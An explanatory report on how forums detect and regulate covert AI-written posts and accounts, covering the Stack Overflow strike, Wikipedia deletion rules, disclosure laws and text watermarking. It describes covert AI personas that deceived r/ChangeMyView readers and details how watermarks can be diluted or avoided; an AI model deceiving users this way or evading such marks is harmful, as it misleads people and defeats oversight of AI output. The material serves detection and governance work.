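Screening in bulk is less risky where fakes are common. If 30% of the accounts applying to join a group were fake, 97% of those flagged by the test with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would be fake, compared with 48% across the whole community. A wrongly declined applicant also loses less than a wrongly removed member who has been there for ten years.

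One forum already automates part of this decision. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a discussion among people who run Discourse forums, a moderator describes an AI agent based on GPT-5.5 that scans new members' topics in certain categories. If a topic looks AI-written, the agent flags it and sends a polite explanation with advice, and a moderator can reverse the decision. The moderator reports that the agent has been very accurate, saves time and avoids arguments. This is encouraging, but a wrongly flagged newcomer may leave without appealing, and the moderator would probably count that case as a success.

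### The Stack Overflow dispute

In 2023, a dispute over how much evidence moderators need led to a strike at Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Moderators of its largest site, the programming forum Stack Overflow, had introduced a temporary ban on AI-generated content soon after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The dispute was mainly about members who pasted in ChatGPT's answers, not about invented personas, but both raise the same problem of proof.

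#### The company's case

On 29 May 2023, Stack Exchange privately told moderators to stop using detection software as evidence and to stop suspending people for AI-generated content, in a message it later published (Stack Exchange, 2023). In its tests, detectors misclassified 32% (±6 percentage points) of posts written before ChatGPT existed as AI-generated. Requiring more than one detector to agree reduced the rate to about 12%, which the company still considered too high.

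Treating a post as AI-written when either of two detectors flagged it gave a false positive rate of about 50%. The company took this to mean that half of the flagged posts could be human-written, but the share could be much higher. If 5% of posts were AI-written and the detectors caught 90% of those, about 91% of the flagged posts would be human-written.

It also found that suspensions for AI use were uneven across countries. Pakistan had 3.6 times as many as its share of participation would predict, Bangladesh 2.7 times, India 1.75 times and the United States 0.6 times. The company blamed detectors that mistake non-native English for AI text. As one member pointed out, people in some countries may have used ChatGPT more, and the comparison can't distinguish the two explanations.

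From then on, moderators could act on a suspected AI post only if its author freely admitted using AI for it. Text obviously left over from a chatbot, such as a mention of ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff, counted as an admission. Suspicious behaviour, such as answering very fast, could justify only a review of the quality of someone's answers. Moderators could still suspend people who repeatedly posted bad answers.

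#### The moderators' case

On 5 June, moderators began a strike. They argued that the new standard made the ban nearly meaningless, since few people confess, and that wrong answers and plagiarism would spread. They also objected that the private instructions were much stricter than the version the company had shown the public.

The moderators replied that they had combined several kinds of evidence rather than relying on detectors alone, so the company's 32% figure was weak evidence of how often they were wrong.

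Stack Overflow defended its policy in IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023). Philippe Beaudette, its vice president of community, said moderators' use of detectors had coincided with a sharp rise in suspensions of people with few or no earlier posts. He said 22% of moderators were on strike. Mithical, a striker, said the strikers made up most of the network's busiest moderation teams.

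In *GPT on the platform*, Beaudette also estimated that Stack Overflow was receiving only 10 to 15 AI-written answers a day, far fewer than some months earlier. If that was right, the low base rate would have made wrongful suspensions more likely. But the estimate relied on an indirect measure, and the moderators' work could also have caused a fall in AI answers.

Neither side knew the most important number, the false positive rate of the moderators' decisions. The company had tested the software, and the moderators had experience but no way to check whether their judgments were right. An obvious way to measure the rate would have been to ask moderators to judge a mixture of old human answers and new ChatGPT ones without knowing which was which.

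#### The outcome

Stack Exchange and its moderators reached an agreement in early August 2023, and the company promised to test how well moderators could recognise AI text. It withdrew its earlier policy and apologised to moderators who had felt accused of racism. Under the interim policy, moderators could act on one strong sign of AI writing or several weak ones. They didn't have to file their reasons each time, but had to give them if the company asked. At the moderators' request, the list of signs stayed private so that people couldn't use it to avoid detection.

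The moderators therefore regained their discretion, and the company gained a way to check it. The ban was still in force in July 2026, according to Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026). Under the site's help page on generative AI, moderators will probably delete an answer they judge to be AI-written, along with the reputation points it earned, and may suspend repeat offenders.

Community Data Science Collective's *AI Didn't Start the Fire* notes that some members left for good even though the rule was restored. It attributes the strike to years of unresolved grievances about how the company treated its volunteers.

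### Wikipedia's rule for obvious cases

Wikipedia's editors publish a page on signs of AI writing, such as excessive bold type, broken formatting code and odd citation styles. Editors are supposed to treat these signs as hints of deeper problems, such as false claims, and not just tidy them up. Tidying alone could make the text harder to detect.

Quick deletion requires much stronger evidence. Editors adopted the rule, known as G15, in August 2025 because people could generate bogus articles faster than volunteers could remove them, as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* reported. An administrator can delete a qualifying page without the usual week of discussion. According to Slashdot's summary of that report, a page qualifies if it contains:

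- text addressed to the person using the chatbot, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on"
- citations of papers that don't exist, or of irrelevant ones, such as beetle research in a computer science article

By May 2026 the rule covered "unambiguously LLM-generated pages". A writer's fondness for formal prose is not enough.

In less obvious cases, editors can remove text they presume AI wrote, and anyone may rescue it. According to Wikipedia's page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, rescuing text may involve checking that reliable sources support it and rewriting it where necessary. A person whose work is wrongly removed can get it back, but doing so takes effort.

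The quick-deletion rule should have a very low false positive rate, since people who write their own articles rarely include a message thanking someone for requesting them. A careless human could still cite the wrong paper, but Wikipedia's editors would want that fixed too. The rule's recall is probably low among operators who check their text, because they can delete a chatbot's opening line in a second. Nobody seems to have published figures for either rate or measured whether the rule has reduced the amount of AI text on Wikipedia.

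Stack Exchange's moderators kept their signs secret because operators can read published ones too. But publishing the signs also lets accused writers see what they are accused of and contest it. Secrecy matters less for fabricated citations, because an operator who replaces them with real, relevant sources has done some of the work that Wikipedia wants from its editors.

A forum can copy the part about leftover chatbot phrases directly. The part about citations won't help with comments that cite no sources, such as one about someone's divorce. Both parts would probably not have exposed the Zurich accounts, because a researcher read every comment before it was posted.

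### Responses short of a ban

When the evidence is too weak for a ban, a moderator can choose a response that does less damage if the account belongs to a person.

| Response | Cost to a human member | Effect on a covert participant |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the member privately | Some annoyance or embarrassment | Slight, since a model can write the reply |
| Limit how often the account posts | Small, except for the busiest members | Stops a flood but not one comment a day |
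| Require a human check | Some effort and possibly privacy | Strong, unless the operator can pass it |
| Remove poor posts, whoever wrote them | Loss of the post | None if the posts are good |
| Ban the account | Loss of reputation, contacts and a place to talk | The operator has to start again |

Asking members whether they used AI is most useful for distinguishing AI-assisted posts from covert participation. A German historian who used ChatGPT to translate an answer, for example, can say so, and the moderator can explain the rule. A denial is weaker evidence, because a model with a persona can generate one too. A nervous or offended member may not answer at all. In its 2023 policy, Stack Exchange also told moderators not to trick people into confessing, which is sensible if confessions are to count as evidence.

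Posting limits suit new accounts and suspected bulk operations. They would not have affected the surviving Zurich accounts, which each posted about once a day.

When an account shows several independent warning signs, the best next step may be to check that a person is running it. This gives moderators evidence that doesn't depend on guesses about prose, but it can still fail if a person passes the check and then lets a model do the writing.

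#### Judging the contribution

A moderator who removes a post for being wrong, irrelevant or repetitive doesn't have to decide who wrote it, and so avoids wrongly accusing anyone of using AI. The company behind Stack Exchange preferred this approach, and it works reasonably well against spam.

The moderators' objection was that finding the errors in a plausible answer takes far longer than generating it. Another problem on discussion forums is that many covert comments are good by the usual standards. The Zurich comments persuaded posters more often than human comments did. A community that cares only about the quality of arguments may accept that result, but members who come to talk to people lose that when the comments are covertly generated, and rules about quality can't prevent it.

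The moderators of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, rejected both a general ban enforced with a text detector and leaving AI text entirely to members' votes, and chose a policy in between.

### What the mistakes cost

#### False accusations

In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) ran three experiments in which participants judged texts by invented freelance writers. Writers suspected of using AI received lower quality ratings and did worse in hiring decisions. The researchers found some evidence that suspicion hurt certain demographic groups more, but suspected writers in all groups were penalized. Participants may also have suspected AI because they already disliked the writing, which would explain part of the link.

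Accusations on forums are often public and hostile. Assenmacher and colleagues say that using "bot" as an insult on Twitter dehumanises people by denying their right to an opinion. A moderator interviewed by Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman treated accusations of AI use in a political subreddit as incivility for similar reasons. Elmas notes that r/RealOrAI, where suspicion of real items grew over a year, at least requires people who call something AI to explain why.

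Arguments over who used AI may also drive onlookers away. One person interviewed for *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) clicks away when these fights break out, while another stays because moderators calm them. A third was glad that Stack Overflow had deleted an AI answer. These are individual remarks, but they suggest members may object to both AI text and the arguments about it.

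Suspicion can also affect people whom nobody has accused. *PeerPen* (2026) examined an AI writing aid for people who answer strangers' posts about mental health. Participants feared that readers who knew such a tool existed would start to doubt every reply, including those written without it. One worried that posters would no longer know whether anyone had actually read what they wrote. Better AI replies would not remove this doubt, because it comes from not knowing who is writing. However, participants were predicting how others would react, and the study did not measure any loss of trust.

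#### Effects on participation

The best measurements are of the overall effects of banning AI text, not of individual wrongful accusations. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) compared changes in 18 Stack Exchange communities that had banned AI text by April 2023 with changes in similar communities that had no ban.

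After a ban, the number of questions rose by 13% on average, and the share that received an accepted answer within the standard time fell by 3.3%. Both changes appeared only in communities outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The number of answers per question stayed the same. Questions increased where chatbots were less reliable and members valued social contact, which suggests that some people ask strangers for help because they want a person to answer. Questions and answers also became longer, and the extra effort may be why good answers took more time.

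Strict rules don't necessarily drive people away, even though moderators enforced these bans partly with unreliable detectors. But some wrongly suspended members could have left without lowering the average, if the gain in other members was larger.

The evidence from Stack Overflow itself looks less encouraging, since *Unraveling the Impact* found fewer first-time contributors there after the restriction. In 2023, Stack Overflow had asked whether false positives might be partly responsible for its loss of people answering questions. Mistaken suspensions might have contributed, since Beaudette said that the suspensions affected newcomers, but some of the missing contributors may be people who would only have posted ChatGPT's answers. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing which suspensions were mistakes.

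#### Missed accounts

The harm from a missed covert participant depends on what the operator wants. A moderator of r/news told Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman that most moderators don't care if an unsuitable post stays up for a few hours. This moderator worried about AI that makes political or commercial manipulators look legitimate. On r/CryptoCurrency, promoters had disguised advertisements as independent research, which could lead members to buy a coin they would otherwise have avoided.

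Members may also feel the harm later, when they learn they have been talking to a language model, as on r/ChangeMyView. A missed account gains reputation over time, which makes it more persuasive and makes it look less suspicious.

These differences justify different thresholds for removal. If a community considers leaving up an account that promotes a fraudulent investment as harmful as a wrongful ban, it can justify removing the account when the probability that a language model runs it is above 50%. For an account that only argues about films, the threshold might reasonably stay at 90% or higher. A wrongful ban also harms a member who has spent years building a reputation under one name more than a correct ban hinders an operator who can open another account the same afternoon.

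## Rules that require AI accounts to identify themselves

A disclosure rule is a community rule, platform policy or law that requires an account's operator to say if a language model runs the account. The operator already knows this, while moderators have to guess. If every operator obeyed such rules, communities would not need classifiers or member reports to detect these accounts.

### What a rule can do without detection

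Some people post AI text without realising that others mind. The German historian who has ChatGPT translate an answer would probably add a note if a rule asked for one. Lloyd and colleagues point out that rules can change behaviour by making norms clear, even when a community can't enforce the rules well. Ma and colleagues report that people wrote in a more socially engaging way after the Stack Exchange bans on AI text. This is consistent with honest members adapting to a rule, although moderators were also deleting posts and suspending accounts at the time.

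A rule also makes sanctions easier to justify once an operator has been exposed in some other way. Ho reported that r/ChangeMyView does not allow undisclosed AI content or bots. When the Zurich researchers revealed their accounts, the moderators could point to a clear breach without having to show that the comments were bad or harmful. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the accounts had also impersonated people by claiming to be, for example, a black man. That charge is easier to dispute, because the accounts invented people rather than copying real ones.

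Laws can add fines, which matter most to operators with a reputation and money to lose. But a fine deters operators only if someone might identify them. If a covert account earns a marketing company $500 and the fine is $10,000, breaking the law is profitable unless the chance of being caught is above 5%. If the only penalty is losing an account that cost $5 to set up, breaking the rule is profitable even if moderators are certain to find the account after it has earned the $500.

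### Ban, label or no rule

Lloyd and colleagues sorted the 4,458 subreddit rules on AI that they found in November 2024. Some rules fit more than one description.

| What the rule does | Share of AI rules |
|---|---|
| Bans AI content outright | 55.2% |
| Bans it with exceptions | 24.2% |
| Expressly allows some uses | 18.5% |
| Requires disclosure | 18.0% |
| Requires posts to be AI-generated | 1.1% |

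About 800 rules in a collection of more than 300,000 subreddits therefore required disclosure. Most AI rules (57%) concerned images or art, while 6.6% mentioned text and 3.3% mentioned bots, though a general ban on "AI content" also covers text.

Subreddits for mutual support were less likely than others to have a rule about AI, although covert AI participants may do the most harm to people who confide in strangers. Lloyd and colleagues suggest that members of these communities may already agree about AI, since communities tend to write rules after an incident reveals a disagreement.

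Platform-wide rules also focus on pictures and sound. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, examined the published policies of 40 large platforms in spring 2025. Fourteen had disclosure rules, but many applied only to realistic media or creative work. Reddit's rules applied to political advertisements. Two platforms, Stack Overflow and the review site Yelp, banned AI content altogether, and 13 had no explicit policy on it.

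#### A full ban

Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, has one of the strictest rules. Its guidelines say, "Don't post generated comments or AI-edited comments." The site's moderator, dang, had earlier written that generated comments were never allowed, but was reluctant to add this to the guidelines, partly because members were handling the problem well.

The written rule, dang later said, was meant to warn people who were unsure of their English and had been running comments through ChatGPT to fix the grammar. Other members had attacked them for it. This reason had little to do with covert participants. One member objected that readers notice only the clumsy AI edits and so can't tell how many harmless ones they have read. The same member wanted a rule against calling other people's comments "AI slop", since the resulting arguments distract from the discussion.

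Under a ban, moderators don't have to judge whether a poster meant to deceive. But a ban also forbids a historian from posting an AI translation, even if the historian discloses it. Communities that agree on most other things can disagree about whether that tradeoff is worthwhile. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) notes that German Wikipedia considered prohibiting generative AI outright, while English Wikipedia allows it under narrow conditions.

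#### Permission with a label

r/ChangeMyView belongs in this group, because its rule is against *undisclosed* AI content. LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, has a more detailed policy. LessWrong requires authors to put "LLM output" in a labelled block. This includes text that a model wrote and a person then edited, and text that a model substantially revised. Light edits don't count, and neither does research help, provided that the author writes the words.

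The distinction is hard to apply. One member asked whether borrowing a three-word phrase from a chatbot would require a label, and others asked about dictated drafts that a model had tidied up. Several readers complained that the block looked so much like ordinary text that they missed it or thought only its first line was AI-written. One person who followed the site through a news feed reader couldn't see the block at all.

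#### No rule about AI

Without a rule about AI, moderators have to rely on older rules. The EA Forum says that feeding popular posts to a model and posting its replies to gain reputation would lead to a ban under its existing rules against spam. Spam rules are harder to apply to an account that posts one thoughtful comment a day.

A few communities welcome AI images. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) describes r/aiArt, which forbids members from questioning whether an image was made with AI, and r/aianimeart, which accepts only AI-generated images. Members of both expect AI images, so posting one doesn't deceive them.

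### What the law requires

#### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which contains its transparency duties, took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament had approved amendments to the Act in June. These postponed penalties for high-risk AI systems, but the chatbot and content rules went ahead, as Fadilpašić (2026), in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*, explained. (The amendments gave systems already on the market extra time to add machine-readable marks.)

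The duties fall on two groups. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. It must design any system that interacts directly with people so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It must also add machine-readable marks to generated content.

Anyone who uses an AI system other than for personal, non-professional purposes is a deployer, and must disclose deepfakes and AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Montti (2026) counts four exemptions open to publishers, including this one, in *EU Commission Article 50 AI Transparency Law Has Four Exemptions*.

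The rules don't clearly classify covert commenters as providers or deployers. Someone who pastes ChatGPT's opinions about films into a forum is at most a deployer, and those opinions would hardly count as a matter of public interest. A company that posts AI comments about vaccines has a stronger duty to disclose them, though it might argue that forum comments aren't meant to inform the public or that an employee checked each one. Someone who builds software that reads threads and replies automatically may count as a provider, even if they built it only for their own use, and would then have to make the software identify itself as AI.

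The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide turnover if that is higher. The Act has also banned harmful AI-based manipulation and deception since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. This ban covers only cases involving significant harm, so it would not apply to most covert participants.

The EU's voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling helps companies comply with the rules on machine-readable marks, deepfakes and public-interest text. It doesn't cover the duty that matters most on a forum, which is to tell people that they are talking to an AI system.

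#### California

California's bot disclosure law has been in force since July 2019. It forbids using a bot to communicate online with a person in California with the intent to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity. The ban applies only if the aim is to deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

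The law covers sites with at least 10 million monthly visitors in the United States, so it leaves out most independent forums. It also defines a bot as an automated account for which all or substantially all of the posts are not the result of a person. An operator who reads and approves every comment, as the Zurich team did, could argue that the account isn't a bot. The law probably wouldn't have applied to the Zurich accounts anyway, since the team wasn't trying to sell anything or win votes.

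#### China

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025 and are much broader. Gao and colleagues say that, at the time of their research, China was the only country with nationwide rules requiring labels on every kind of AI content in public online spaces. Users must declare AI content when they post it. Platforms must check files for hidden marks and label the content accordingly. If they find no mark but detect other traces of AI, they must label it as suspected AI.

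The table shows how the three laws would apply to a covert persona that posts automatically on a large forum.

| What the persona does | EU, Article 50 | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a product for its seller | Covered if the operator counts as a provider | Covered if it deceives people about the content | Covered |
| Argues about an election | Covered if the operator counts as a provider, and possibly as public-interest text | Covered if it deceives people to influence a vote | Covered |
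| Chats about films | Covered if the operator counts as a provider | Not covered | Covered |

There seems to be no publicly known penalty against the operator of a covert forum account under either the EU's or California's law. This is unsurprising in the EU, where the law has applied for four months. California's law is more than seven years old. Its narrow scope may partly explain the lack of known penalties, and prosecutors also have to find out who is behind an account. China's regulator has announced action against accounts over unlabelled AI content, but it is unclear from this whether any of them belonged to covert participants.

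### How often people label AI text

Covert participants by definition break rules that require AI accounts to identify themselves, so compliance rates can describe only people who use AI under their own names or operators who are open about their bots.

The largest measurement of compliance with disclosure rules comes from scientific publishing, where authors sign their work and risk their careers by breaking the rules. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing*, found that about 70% of the journals they examined had AI policies, most of which required disclosure. They also checked the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 disclosed AI use. Nobody knows how many of these papers were written with AI, but if only 10% were, about 1% of those disclosed it. Some authors may have thought that minor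 editing didn't count.

Forum members have even less reason to disclose. The EA Forum at first required authors to disclose AI writing at the top of a post. Its moderators reported that some people who hadn't used AI, or had used it only for research, added unnecessary disclosures, while others posted low-effort AI text with a note claiming that they had edited it substantially.

On 3 July 2026 the forum stopped asking for disclosure and began running each post through Pangram's classifier. It now adds one of three labels, from "Partly AI-written" to "~Entirely AI Written", or no label. The moderators set the boundaries so that some posts containing a little AI text would go unlabelled. Authors can preview their label and dispute it. The moderators call the classifier "remarkably accurate", but don't say how they checked it. Posts on the forum are often long, which makes them easier to classify.

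Bans don't reliably stop people from posting AI content either. *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (2024) compared 24 art communities that banned AI images with 33 whose rules didn't mention them. In 2022 and 2023, posters admitted that an image was AI-generated 4,458 times in the communities with a ban (about 186 per community) and 1,540 times in the others (about 47 per community).

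This doesn't show that bans attract AI images, because the communities with bans may have been larger, or may have introduced the ban because AI images were already a problem, and some of the posts may be older than the rule. Posts that were admitted or suspected to be AI made up only 0.49% of all image posts. But thousands of people apparently either didn't know about the rules or didn't care, and the count leaves out anyone who posted AI images without admitting it or being suspected.

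Platforms seldom punish people for failing to label AI content. In Gao and colleagues' review, 13 platforms added labels themselves when they detected AI content. Only five threatened penalties for repeated failures to disclose, and two let people appeal a mistaken label.

### What a label does to readers

#### Persuasion

A disclosure rule would protect the readers of every account that obeyed it if labels made people more resistant to AI arguments. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether labels have this effect in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some were told that a human policy expert had written it, and some saw no label.

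The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. More than 90% of participants who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it.

So readers who know that an argument comes from a model may find it just as convincing. However, the label the participants saw called the AI model an expert, which may have made its message more persuasive. The participants had also agreed to read one message, whereas forum members can scroll past a labelled comment. On LessWrong, one reader reported skipping most of the labelled sections.

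The messages in the experiment argued about policy and didn't rely on invented personal experiences. A label would do more damage to the Zurich account that claimed to have worked as a surrogate mother, because readers would know the experience was false. The experiment therefore shows that a label may not weaken an argument, but it doesn't test how a label affects a false personal story.

#### Trust and cooperation

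Labels have clearer effects when readers care about who is speaking. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak found that people describing a difficult situation felt more heard by AI-written replies than by human-written ones, but felt less heard when they learned that a reply came from AI. On a support forum, a label could make a kind reply less comforting. This may give operators a reason to avoid labels, but it also shows that whether a reply came from AI matters to recipients.

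In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019), people played a repeated game in which both players gain by cooperating, but each is tempted to cheat. Bots were better than people at getting a partner to cooperate when the partner thought the bots were human, but disclosing that they were bots removed this advantage.

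### Does honesty get punished?

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on trust in people such as professors, managers and creative workers. People who disclosed that they had used AI were consistently trusted less than those who didn't disclose it, whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use.

These results suggest when a member who cares only about reputation would hide AI use. Suppose a member loses 1 unit of trust by disclosing it and 2 units by being exposed. Hiding it then protects the member's reputation better, on average, whenever the chance of exposure is below 50%. The chance is usually much lower than that on a forum where readers do little better than guessing and moderators rarely act on a classifier alone. Even if exposure lost the member five times as much trust as disclosure,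 hiding would still be the better choice whenever the chance was below 20%.

One LessWrong author had used a model heavily in several popular posts and thought that the labelled block would make readers dismiss them as slop. The author wrote that, had the rule existed at the time, the choice would have been to break it or publish on a personal blog. LessWrong moderators replied that the posts looked fine and that their automated detector would not have flagged them. This reassured the author, but it also meant that in practice the standard was whether the text looked AI-written, not how it had been produced.

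Other members welcomed the policy. One said that having to track which sentences came from Claude helped with clear thinking. Disclosure rules therefore don't always cause shame, and a small note about translation may cause less of it than a warning box across the top of a post. EA Forum members suggested a short scale, such as "minimal" or "major" use, for similar reasons.

Bots that identify themselves may also be penalised for it. YouTube removed many of the first comments by the openly labelled fact-checking bot, perhaps because of the label.

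### Can disclosure replace detection?

The best argument for relying on disclosure is that much AI text comes from people who aren't trying to deceive anyone. In Pangram's Reddit sample, AI text was about 20 times as common as the Zurich accounts' comments were on r/ChangeMyView. If most AI text comes from real members, a disclosure rule that they accept could identify most of it without falsely accusing careful or autistic writers of being machines. Detection can't avoid such accusations, and they may do more harm than a few undetected accounts.

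The argument against these rules is that the accounts members most need to know about are run by people who won't disclose them. Labels can even help those accounts, because readers who are used to seeing AI text labelled may assume that a person wrote anything unlabelled.

Communities and governments that rely on disclosure have also added detection. The EA Forum replaced authors' disclosure statements with a classifier, LessWrong runs one alongside its labelled blocks, and China requires platforms to look for traces of AI. One LessWrong moderator doubted that authors could correctly judge their own use of AI. Stack Exchange's attempt to rely mostly on confessions led to the moderators' strike.

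Disclosure is more useful for reducing the work moderators must do to detect covert participants. Suppose a forum receives 10,000 posts, including 400 that real members wrote with AI and 20 that covert participants wrote. A classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. If four fifths of the honest members label their AI posts, moderators can check only the flagged posts without a label.

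| | No labels | 80% of honest members label their AI posts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged posts to check | 474 | 186 |
| Covert posts among them | 18 | 18 |
| Purely human posts among them | 96 | 96 |

The moderators find the same 18 covert posts with less than half the work. But more than half of the flagged posts are now written entirely by people, compared with a fifth before. A moderator who assumed that anyone with a flagged, unlabelled post had broken the disclosure rule would usually be wrong.

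A disclosure rule can work without a classifier when several people know about the deception. If a marketing agency runs 50 personas, its employees or clients could report it to a regulator or give a moderator its list of accounts. This kind of reporting isn't possible when one person runs a single persona alone, because nobody else knows about it.

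## Watermarks and records of where a text came from

An operator can ignore a disclosure rule but has less control over a watermark that the model's provider adds to the text. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice. Readers can't see it, but software with the provider's secret key can detect it, even in text that a classifier would label as human. Google has watermarked text from its Gemini apps since 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI followed in the second half of 2026. Forum moderators mostly have no way to check for these watermarks.

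### Marking and checking a text

One of the simplest methods comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023). For each token that the model writes, the provider's software goes through these steps:

1. It combines the secret key with the last few tokens and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. The generator picks a fixed share of the vocabulary as favoured, or "green", tokens.
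3. The software slightly raises the model's scores for the green tokens.
4. The model chooses the next token in the usual way, and the process starts again with a new green list.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". "Grey" and "overcast" would both fit. If only "grey" is green there, the model becomes a little more likely to choose it. The list of green words changes with the preceding words, so the text doesn't end up full of "grey". Where only one word makes sense, the watermark has almost no effect on the choice.

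To check a text, software with the same key recreates the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the model, as the follow-up paper *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) points out. People who don't know the key use green tokens only as often as chance predicts. The test measures how far a text departs from that:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

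T is the number of tokens checked, g is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green at each step. Chance alone would produce about γT green tokens, and the square root is the standard deviation of the green count. A z of 4 means the text has four standard deviations more green tokens than expected by chance.

#### How much text a forum would need

Suppose that half of the vocabulary is green at each step (γ = 0.5) and 60% of the tokens in a watermarked text are green.

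| Text | Tokens | Green tokens | z | Chance that an unmarked text scores as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reply | 40 | 24 | 1.3 | 1 in 10 |
| Long comment | 300 | 180 | 3.5 | 1 in 3,800 |
| Very long comment | 400 | 240 | 4.0 | 1 in 32,000 |

With the usual threshold of 4, the checker would therefore need about 400 tokens, or 300 words. At that length it would still miss about half of the marked comments, because 60% is the average share of green tokens and some comments fall below it. To catch 95% of them, it would need about 790 tokens per comment.

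A provider can make the watermark stronger by favouring green tokens more heavily, but this somewhat lowers the quality of the writing. In one setting, Kirchenbauer and colleagues reached an average z above 5 with only 35 tokens by having the software compare several possible continuations as it wrote, which makes green tokens more common. If half of the vocabulary were green, a z of 5 would require about 92% of the 35 tokens to be green.

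#### Pooling an account's posts

The value of z grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so ten marked replies of 40 tokens, scored together, give the same z on average as one marked comment of 400. Watermarks could therefore be much more useful for judging accounts than single posts.

Pooling posts also works better here than it does with a classifier. A classifier may wrongly flag every post by a person with a formal style, but the green lists are effectively random to anyone without the key, so no style should match them consistently. The checker must ignore repeated sentences, because a signature that happens to contain many green tokens would otherwise count each time it appeared.

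If only half of an account's tokens carry the watermark, the checker needs four times as much text as it would if all of them did, and if only a fifth do, it needs 25 times as much.

Some watermarks suffer more from this than others. In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) analysed OpenAI's method, textGrain, in texts where only some tokens keep the mark. For a text of n tokens, they write the marked share as n^−p. They measure the model's freedom to choose words by the total probability of all tokens except the likeliest, which they write as n^−q. The basic form of textGrain can be detected in very long texts when p + q is below 1/2. An older method, Gumbel-max, only requires 2p + q to be below 1, which is easier to satisfy.

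As a rough illustration, if a text has 10,000 tokens and q = 0.2, the likeliest token has a probability of about 84%. TextGrain would then need about 6% of the tokens to keep the mark, and Gumbel-max would need about 2.5%. The theorem describes what happens as texts grow without limit, so these percentages aren't exact thresholds for a real account.

### SynthID-Text and its test on 20 million answers

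Google's method, SynthID-Text, also uses a key and the preceding tokens, but it doesn't have to change the model's scores. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a kind of tournament. The model draws several candidates for the next token, and the key gives each one a random-looking number. The candidates are compared in pairs, and the one with the higher number goes on to the next round until one is left. The checker recalculates the numbers for a finished text, and a high average suggests that it carries the mark.

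If every number is 0 or 1 with equal chance, the winner of a single round between two different words has a 1 three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time for an unmarked word. If both candidates are the same word, the round changes nothing, so predictable text again carries little of the mark.

Dathathri and colleagues compared watermarked and unwatermarked text across nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This is strong evidence that the watermark doesn't make the text worse, but the comparison didn't measure how reliably a checker would find the watermark in a forum comment.

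Independent researchers can test the published version of SynthID-Text on open models. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested it on two such models. The watermark affected the quality of prose no more than a different random seed did. Detection was close to chance on code, so a forum like Stack Overflow could expect little help with answers that are mostly code.

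### Who marks text, and who can check it

EU law is the main reason for the recent change. According to the law firm Bristows, systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. The companies have applied the marks differently.

| Provider | Text that carries a watermark | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Output of all current Claude models, worldwide; less reliable for some older models with unusual settings | Approved organisations, such as regulators, media, fact-checkers and researchers, and some business customers checking their own output |
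| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex text for eligible users in the EU; text from the developer interface (API) only if the customer switches the mark on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Google | Gemini apps and, according to Google staff, the API | No public tool for text |

The details for Claude come from Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, and those for OpenAI come from Rijo (2026), *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Neither company lists forum moderators among its eligible organisations. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI mark and does not identify the user.

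OpenAI's opt-in watermark leaves a large gap in detecting covert participants. Anyone who connects a model to a forum account through software is likely to use the API, and a covert operator has no reason to turn the watermark on.

Even paying customers have had trouble finding out whether the text they received was watermarked. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a staff member first said that API text carried no watermark and then corrected this. Customers couldn't have checked for themselves, because Google's portal checks only images, video and audio.

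An outsider can try to infer from a model's behaviour whether it has a watermark. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, had Claude copy a string of digits thousands of times and then choose one of four fruits. If a watermark is active, the digits just before the choice should bias the choice in a consistent direction.

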